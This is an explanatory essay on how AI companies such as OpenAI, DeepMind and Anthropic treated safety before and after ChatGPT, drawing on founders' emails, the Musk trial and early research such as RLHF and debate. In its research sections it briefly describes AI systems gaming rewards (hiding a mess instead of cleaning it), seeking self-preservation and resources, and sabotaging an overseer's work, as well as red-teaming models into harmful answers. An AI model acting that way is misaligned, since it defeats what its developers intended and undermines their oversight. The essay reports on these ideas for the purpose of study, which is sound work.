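# AI companies and safety before and after ChatGPT

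## The companies, the kinds of safety and what counts as caring

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. One of them, OpenAI, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the following year, AI safety went from a specialist subject to the topic of government summits and public company pledges. People have argued ever since about how to interpret that change. Some say the companies had worried about their technology for years and finally found an audience. Others say the worry was marketing, or appeared only once politicians began asking questions.

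Evidence supports both accounts, and part of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Safety" covers at least three kinds of work, and a company can show that it cares about any of them in several ways, some much easier to fake than others.

### The companies

Who paid for each company before 2022 matters because it affects how much the company could afford to hold back.

- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It raised more than $50 million, according to Silicon UK, and The Christian Post's *Google Buys DeepMind, a $500M Artificial Intelligence Firm* listed Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its investors. Google bought it in January 2014, for about $500 million in that report and about $400 million in eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind* (2014), and funded it from then on.
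- Google also had AI researchers of its own, chiefly in a group named Google Brain, and paid for them out of its advertising business. It merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.
- OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers, among them Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, pledged $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Microsoft put in a further $1 billion in 2019.
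- Microsoft paid for its own AI work out of software and cloud computing.
- Meta, whose name was Facebook until October 2021, ran a large AI laboratory on advertising revenue.
- Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left to found Anthropic at the start of 2021. At least nine colleagues joined them, by the count in AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn led the first investment round, which Anthropic (2021) announced that May. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in 2022, when Anthropic had around 40 staff.

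Google, Microsoft and Meta could pay for research that never became a product. OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money from investors, so withholding a system was likely to cost them more. Needing investors also gave them a reason to talk about safety, since some of those investors, especially Tallinn, had worried about AI for years.

### Language models and ChatGPT

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers feed it an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it repeatedly until it is good at guessing the next word. The program writes by guessing a word, adding it to the text and guessing again. It picks up its facts and manners from the writing it was fed, without anyone typing them in. It also picks up the prejudices in that writing, as Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) pointed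 out about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

A model in that raw state continues text rather than answering questions. ChatGPT was a language model that OpenAI had tuned for conversation. According to OpenAI (2022), the company started with a model that had finished training early that year on Microsoft's computers. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that scored highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People could ask ChatGPT to explain a subject simply, write computer code or compose a birthday note (Curry, 2022, *OpenAI Launches AI Dialogue Model ChatGPT*).

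### Three meanings of "safety"

Some people use "safety" to mean preventing very capable future systems from permanently escaping human control or helping someone kill a great many people, dangers usually called catastrophic risk. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Catastrophic Conception and find it as old as the phrase "AI safety".

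Others mean present harms, those from systems already in use. Kahn's Fortune article, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023), lists harms including racial and sexual bias, training data that companies took without consent, underpaid contractors who label the data, carbon emissions and lost jobs. Researchers on these subjects usually call their field AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI. They accept that much of the field does not use the term that way, and the field's actual usage is what matters for interpreting old company statements.

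Safety can also mean the ordinary work of keeping a product decent and secure. Companies filter abusive content, train a chatbot to refuse requests for dangerous instructions, and try to stop users from tricking it into breaking its rules. Any firm that sells a chatbot needs some of this, whatever it believes about the future, much as an online forum needs moderators. OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT dealt almost entirely with this kind of safety and the previous one. The company warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and that its content filter would make mistakes, but it did not mention catastrophic risk.

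Some safety specialists would not count alignment as a kind of safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have confused safety with alignment and capability testing, when the word should mean protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets in a particular setting.

OpenAI divided its safety work differently again in December 2023. One safety team handled current products and a "superalignment" team handled future systems that outstrip human abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). A "preparedness" team dealt with dangers from the most capable new models. Aleksander Madry, who ran it, described safety in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* as a spectrum, with bad people exploiting AI systems at one end and bad AI systems harming people at the other. A recruitment tool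 that ranks women lower does not clearly fit at either end. OpenAI covered bias, false answers and misuse on a separate page, to which it referred readers of its policy on catastrophic risk, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. On the technical side, the blogger thezvi observed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that what works best on today's models will probably not work on the later, harder problem.

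A company can get very different grades for different kinds of safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The Chinese developer Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms, one notch below OpenAI and a full letter above Meta. It got an F for existential safety, which covers its strategy and research for keeping very advanced systems under control. A reader could fairly call Alibaba middling or failing, depending on whether they worry more about biased or abusive output or about losing control of AI. The institute has a point of view, since it exists to reduce large-scale risks and Tallinn helped to found it, and Alibaba did not answer its survey. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which may reflect the difficulty of the subject as much as a lack of effort.

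Many disputes over whether the companies cared about safety were partly disputes about which kind of safety counted. Kahn reported in May 2023 that some experts saw AI executives' talk of extinction as "a cynical ploy" to hype their products and distract regulators from harms already happening. An executive who had worried about superintelligence since 2010 but never thought about biased outputs would satisfy people concerned about extinction and confirm the suspicions of those concerned about existing harms.

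AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom correct each other because they seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category, although, judging by keywords, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had touched on both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field's concerns. Much of that is probably specialisation rather than hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that where the two fields merely coexist, an organisation can invoke the other side's concerns as cover and change nothing. A claim such as "Google cared about safety in 2020" can't be checked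 unless the kind of safety is specified.

### Five tests of caring

Outsiders can check what a company said about safety, what it spent, what it held back, which binding limits it accepted, and which promises it later kept. These are indirect evidence of caring, which nobody can observe directly, especially in a company whose staff disagree.

Stated concern is the easiest of these to find and takes the least effort to produce. A dated statement proves that the people in charge knew of a danger, but not that they meant to act. Wording can also change. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of OpenAI's founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website has only "as possible", without "safely". There may be a mundane explanation, but the difference is a reason to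 prefer dated copies to live pages.

The staff, money and computing power that a company gives to safety reveal more about its priorities, provided one also knows the company's totals. Ten safety researchers are a quarter of a company of 40 but a tiny share of one of 100,000. It can also be hard to tell which work should count as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that present advances in capability as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise along with capability. RLHF is hard to classify even in good faith, because it cut harmful and untruthful answers, by OpenAI's account, and also helped to make a product that people wanted to use. Anthropic's $580 million is hard to classify too. The company said that the money would build large-scale infrastructure for studying the safety of large models, but such infrastructure can also produce a more capable model.

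Restraint means delaying, limiting or withholding a system that the company could have released. It is the closest of the five to a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for a company that did not mean it. But a company can also withhold a product because it is unreliable, a legal risk or a threat to the company's main business. Outsiders rarely know which reason applies, and they may not know that the product exists.

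The test of binding governance is whether someone can stop the chief executive. Axios reported that under OpenAI's December 2023 policy, the chief executive would make day-to-day decisions and the board could overrule him. Such a rule shows that a company accepted a limit in advance, but not that anyone will use the power or that the company will leave the rule unchanged once it hurts the company. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal safety group.

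Checking whether a company kept its promises is the strictest test, and also the slowest. It works only on specific promises, since nobody can show that a company broke a vow to "prioritise safety", and the result comes years after the promise. The institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if certain danger thresholds came close. Even a broken promise doesn't show whether the company meant it at the time.

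### Sincere and reactive

That last point is about motive, which people often confuse with timing. A concern was sincere if the people responsible believed in the danger and wanted to reduce it. It was reactive if they would not have acted when they did without outside pressure, such as from a rival or a regulator. Dates are a good guide to whether a concern was reactive, because nothing a company did before 30 November 2022 can be a response to ChatGPT. But they are little help in judging motive, which requires private documents, evidence of what the company gave up, and examples of conduct that nobody expected to become public.

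A company's concern about safety can be both sincere and a response to outside pressure. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It also presented the document as one way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made that July, which were public promises that no law enforces. Outside pressure therefore probably influenced the timing, but the staff who wrote the document may still have believed every word, some of them for years.

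A company can also raise a danger long before anyone asks about it, to attract recruits or investors. So timing alone doesn't show whether a company's concern was genuine, either for worries voiced before ChatGPT or for the pledges of 2023, which followed public alarm.

### Timeline, 2010 to 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
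| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce it as a non-profit laboratory |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| Early 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 25 May 2023 | Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits publish a joint paper on testing models for extreme risks, as Kahn reported the next day |
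| July 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and others make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) |

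## What the companies said about danger before ChatGPT

The record of what AI companies said about danger before ChatGPT is partly public and partly private. The public record consists of interviews, blog posts, open letters and announcements. The private record is mostly emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged between 2015 and 2019, which came out because Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and the company in 2024. People tend to write more frankly to colleagues than to reporters, so comparing the two records is a fair check on whether the public concern was sincere.

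The same fear appears in both the private messages and the announcements. The messages also contain a lot about beating Google, hiring and who would be in charge, but very little of that reached the announcements.

### Public warnings

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and was its chief scientist. The company's stated mission was to build human-level machine intelligence. In 2011 he told the website LessWrong in an interview that such intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast he still held when TIME profiled him in 2023. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of humans dying out within a year of such a system at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also feared that if mainstream researchers came to the subject late, companies and governments might panic in secret and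 start an arms race.

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published two blog posts on the dangers of AI. He was then running Y Combinator, an incubator for start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

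Altman argued that a machine could wipe out humans without being malicious. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and humans are using a lot of the resources. A system that was given some goal and didn't care about people either way might therefore get rid of them in passing, as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. Surviving also helps with most goals, so the system might try to preserve itself even if nobody had asked it to. Altman would not say whether this was ten years away or a hundred.

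In the second post, copied in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked for regulation. He wanted governments to look out for groups training such systems and to make companies show regulators their current capabilities from time to time. Past some checkpoint, the law might require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, or to let outsiders review parts of their code. He doubted that these rules would stop anything except accidents. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic about six years later.

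In June 2015 Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, recorded the remark and Altman's advice that President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The remark fits what Altman had written in earnest, though it was quoted as a joke.

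In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit whose company grades appear above, circulated an open letter on AI research, and senior people from every frontier developer that existed at the time signed it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that the first signatories included all three DeepMind founders and half a dozen other Google staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists Ilya Sutskever (then at Google), Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz, Facebook's AI chief Yann LeCun, and Musk.

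The letter committed its signatories to little. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", and its text did not mention extinction. Someone who considered superintelligence a fantasy could honestly sign it.

The Asilomar principles of 2017 went further. Two of them, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, state that systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict safety and control measures, and that nobody should develop superintelligence for the benefit of one state or organisation. Altman and Amodei both appear in the institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), the guest list for the conference behind the principles. But *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists LeCun, a sceptic about existential risk, among those who agreed to the principles, so a signature is weak evidence of what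 the signatory feared.

OpenAI said less about danger in its founding announcement of December 2015 than Altman had on his blog. It wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the word "safely" from OpenAI's website a day after the launch, but the word is no longer there.

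### The founders' emails

The fullest collection is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, whose compiler checked every message against the originals. It begins with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf.

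Altman had already set out most of OpenAI's later reasoning in that email. He argued that the technology was dangerous and nobody could prevent it, so better people should build it sooner. Someone who accepts this argument will respond to a growing fear of AI by building faster. Its weak step is the claim that nobody could prevent the technology. Altman gave no reason for it, although he was publicly asking governments to regulate the same technology.

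A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. He wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including the two of them and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology where the right use wasn't obvious. He also had a public letter on regulation ready, and proposed holding it until the lab was running, when he expected more people to support it. He was plainly managing the publicity, but the letter asked for constraints on the kind of lab he was about to start. Musk replied that he agreed on everything. In November Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

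#### Beating Google

On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind, Google's lab, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

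Fear of catastrophe is hard to separate from ordinary business rivalry in these messages, and the writers may not have separated them either. Musk had signed the same open letter as DeepMind's founders, but he mainly feared that they would gain too much power. That danger is different from a machine escaping human control, and it calls for a different remedy. A second lab might keep power from being concentrated, but it would not obviously help keep machines under control, and could make that problem worse if the labs rush each other.

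OpenAI's founders were also ready to believe that other people's safety work was for show. In a January 2018 email, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. He also claimed that Demis Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, to draw attention away from OpenAI.

#### Openness

OpenAI publicly presented itself as a lab that would share its research. Within a week, the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this to sending every household instructions for an atomic device that blows up half the planet if the builder makes a mistake. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court files sent Musk the post and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders.

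Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, answered the same morning. The blogger was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from unremarkable to overwhelmingly capable very quickly. Sutskever wrote that if this can happen, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. So as OpenAI got closer to its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup".

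This email supports two opposite complaints about OpenAI. The founders let the public admire OpenAI's openness, which they privately regarded as temporary and useful for hiring. Yet their reason for eventually abandoning it was safety, and they already had that reason three weeks after the launch. They didn't keep it entirely private, either. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired, including one that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though he left out the part about recruitment. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected to publish less for safety reasons.

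#### Control

In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it at the start. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and said it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking about what their own shares might be worth. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

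This email is the hardest of them to explain as public relations. The writers were writing only to their own circle, they risked losing their biggest donor, and the email reflects badly on them. It is good evidence that at least two founders took the prospect of AGI seriously enough to quarrel over it.

The strongest statement about machines escaping human control is in Brockman's email of January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to put increasing effort into the problem. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The passage about everyone dying comes under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool".

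The previous July, Sutskever had sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building safe AGI. The list included the best results in the field each year, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, a much larger staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, but not safety research.

### Companies with other worries

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". A New York Times reporter sent this and other remarks of his to Musk's office in April 2016, and they appear in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Zuckerberg said machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were far more likely to cause disaster. He also said AI was already doing good, citing a system that could diagnose skin cancer from a phone.

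Altman had acknowledged in his blog post that other disasters were more likely, but he argued that AI was unusual because it could kill everyone. The comparison with disease therefore did not rebut his argument.

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, replied that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, and that a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. Altman meant his hand-washing argument to get around this objection by assuming only a goal and a shortage of resources. The two sides disagreed about whether a capable system would come to seek survival and resources as a means to other ends, and in 2016 neither had a system on which to test this.

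The sceptics had a good case on timing. Sutskever himself told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that OpenAI was "doing pretty badly with language". A company that focused on existing products was dealing with harms it could observe. When Musk responded to Zuckerberg's remarks, his example of AI turning nasty was a Microsoft chatbot.

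Microsoft and Google mostly talked about harms of that kind. In its 2018 AI Principles, Google promised to avoid unfair bias, protect privacy and test its systems for safety, and ruled out designing weapons. Microsoft adopted principles on fairness, reliability and privacy the same year. Their corporate policies were not about the longer term, but neither company had ignored it altogether. Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the main American association of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009, before DeepMind existed.

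By contrast, OpenAI's founders emailed each other about the fate of humanity for several years but hardly mentioned bias, privacy or the people whom ordinary software might treat unfairly.

### Musk and Altman under oath

In the spring of 2026, Musk argued before a jury in Oakland, California, that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's original mission, so both sides had to explain what that mission had been. Musk testified first, for more than seven hours over three days. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he said the company grew out of a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for preferring people. Musk said he then decided that the world needed the opposite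 of Google, "an open-source nonprofit".

He also said that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that his brother found his constant talk about it a "buzzkill". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* noted that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute the danger. Savitt asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. He suggested that Musk's concern grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he had since founded, was for-profit. The judge had already found it "ironic" that he was building such a company despite the risks his lawyers described.

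Altman testified on 12 May that OpenAI's founders had not thought any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He recalled that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died, and that Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman also said Musk promised to give up control after the early days but would not sign a contract committing him to do so (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

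Musk's lawyer attacked Altman's honesty rather than his account of 2015. The day before, Sutskever had confirmed that he once wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Axios concluded in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* that neither side had offered a clean story.

The older documents allow a partial check on both men. Altman's account of 2017 matches the distressed email from Sutskever and Brockman, who wrote at the time that he had "stood his ground" over control when they had been ready to let it slide. In the same email, they wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Altman's own plan of June 2015 would have given the last word to five people, including himself.

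Musk's fear of Google appears throughout the emails, but his quarrel with Page is not in them, and the "Yup" of January 2016 is hard to reconcile with his testimony about open source. The best support for his early concern comes from outside the case. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that by August 2015, before OpenAI existed, Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers studying the dangers of AI and similar risks. Two of the better-known institutes in the field were then operating on about $1 million a year each.

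### How far to trust the record

The two sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI chose which of these emails to make public. OpenAI published its first batch in March 2024 in answer to the suit, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported, to show that Musk had endorsed its fundraising. It released a second batch while Musk was trying to block its conversion to a for-profit company. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* summarised that batch as showing that Musk had wanted a for-profit with himself in charge. Brockman's line about everyone dying comes from OpenAI's own releases. Altman's "first-class requirement" comes from the court documents, where it helped Musk argue that there had been a safety mission to betray. Both sides had more use for emails that showed the founders worrying about danger than for any that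 showed them unconcerned.

Much of what the founders discussed never went into email. They repeatedly arranged to talk by phone, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in writing. The lawsuit also made only OpenAI's correspondence public, and there is nothing similar from inside DeepMind or Facebook to compare with their leaders' public statements.

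Legg told TIME in 2023, when AI risk was front-page news, that he used to raise the dangers of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. That recollection would be weak evidence alone, but he said much the same thing in a 2011 interview, when he had little to gain from it. Musk's story about Page has no similar early record to support it.

Employees did not always share their founders' views, and a company's safety staff could be more worried than its founders. Legg said that many of the people he raised the subject with found it "completely bonkers". The group he set up for DeepMind staff interested in AGI had about 600 members in 2023, roughly a quarter of the company. In January 2018, members of OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, a plan the leadership had been considering and soon dropped. At Google, some of the researchers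 who signed the 2015 letter were evidently more worried than Page, if Musk's account of him is right.

Leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI were describing AI as a possible cause of human extinction seven to eleven years before ChatGPT, in public and, at OpenAI, also in private. Even with the caveats above, they cannot have invented the idea in 2023 to impress regulators or advertise a chatbot. The record doesn't show that Microsoft or Meta, as companies, shared that early alarm. It also doesn't show what any founder was prepared to give up, because in Altman's case the fear of AI was also the argument for building it.

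## Safety research: people, money and papers

A company invests in safety when it puts people, money or computing power into work meant mainly to prevent harm from AI. By 2016 some of the worries in the founders' emails had become research problems, and over the next six years staff at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic published papers on them. The best-known technique from this research also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The companies' investment is much harder to measure than their published research, because no law made them disclose their safety staff or budgets and many researchers worked on safety and products at once.

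### Early papers without a product

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five research problems that come up when a machine learns to perform a task. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains the list with the original paper's example, a household cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
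- Reward hacking: it finds a loophole in its score, for instance by hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up.
- Scalable supervision: its owner has no time to check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: while trying out faster ways to mop, it sticks the mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it meets conditions unlike the ones it trained in.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called these problems accidents, and a reader could take them seriously without believing in superintelligence. But the first is a small version of Altman's argument that a machine could kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

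DeepMind turned problems of this kind into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented a set of small grid worlds in which a program moves around and collects reward. Each world also keeps a safety score that the program never sees. A program with a high reward and a low safety score has done what its designer measured but not what the designer wanted. The researchers conceded that these long-term problems might not matter much until someone built powerful general systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used text versions of these worlds to test language models, which received the grid and the possible moves but no explanation of the goal or the rules.

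*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed a way to supervise AI systems when their answers are too complicated for people to judge reliably. Two systems argue about a question in short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

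They supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who hears a single answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. If perfect players debate the answer, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger.

In their first experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed, and the judge was an image classifier that received only a few of the picture's pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Because the judge was a program, the experiment didn't show whether a clever debater could mislead a person.

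Debate was still a proposal seven years later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) set out what a company would have to establish before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging the company's work. One requirement is that a system good at debate is also mostly honest, and the research to support that argument is unfinished.

Apart from prestige and recruitment, OpenAI had little commercial reason to pay for this work in 2018, and DeepMind had little reason to pay for its gridworlds paper. The papers are decent evidence that people who controlled budgets took the long-term problem seriously, though a few researchers' salaries are a small cost for a well-funded lab.

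### How human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT, seemed to have little to do with business when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on it in June 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train machines on tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which it is hard to write down a formula for success. A machine trained on a crude formula often scores well without doing what people wanted. The paper connected this difficulty to recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

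Shane Legg of DeepMind and Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, both helped write the paper. The two labs worked together on it even while OpenAI's founders privately worried about DeepMind.

The method has three steps:

1. A machine tries things out. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second program, called the reward model, learns to predict which clip the person will pick.
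3. The machine practises by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process repeats.

The reward model gives every moment in a clip a score and adds the scores up. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two clips, it predicts the person's choice like this:

P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted chance is 50% when the totals are equal and about 88% when A is ahead by two points. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Elo ratings in chess use a similar rule to turn a gap in points into a chance of winning.

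The reward model saves much human labour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the machine's behaviour, and in the experiments with human raters, the raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours giving it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers had alignment in mind, but the basic technique already existed. They cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from people's ratings and preferences, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two of them.

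### From alignment method to product

Almost five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's own. It used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final trial-and-error stage. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models.

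The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two standard tests of bias. Ouyang and his co-authors acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not with human values in general.

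The team described this as safety work, and the drop in false and toxic answers supports that, but it was also product development. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, 11% asked for brainstorming help, and the main test was whether contractors liked the answers to prompts from other customers. A small model that people prefer to one a hundred times its size is also much cheaper to run.

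Anthropic published a similar project the following month. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their models about once a week with fresh human ratings. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes how the company gathered these ratings. In some conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and labelled which answer was more harmful. Models trained on both kinds of rating were significantly more harmless than models trained only to be helpful. Anthropic also published a paper on red-teaming that year, and DeepMind used human feedback to train Sparrow, a research chatbot.

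The two companies reported different side effects. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax", but they could greatly reduce it by mixing some of the original training back in. Bai and colleagues found that their training improved performance on almost all such tests. If safety training makes a model more capable, a company has a commercial reason to fund it even if it doesn't care about safety.

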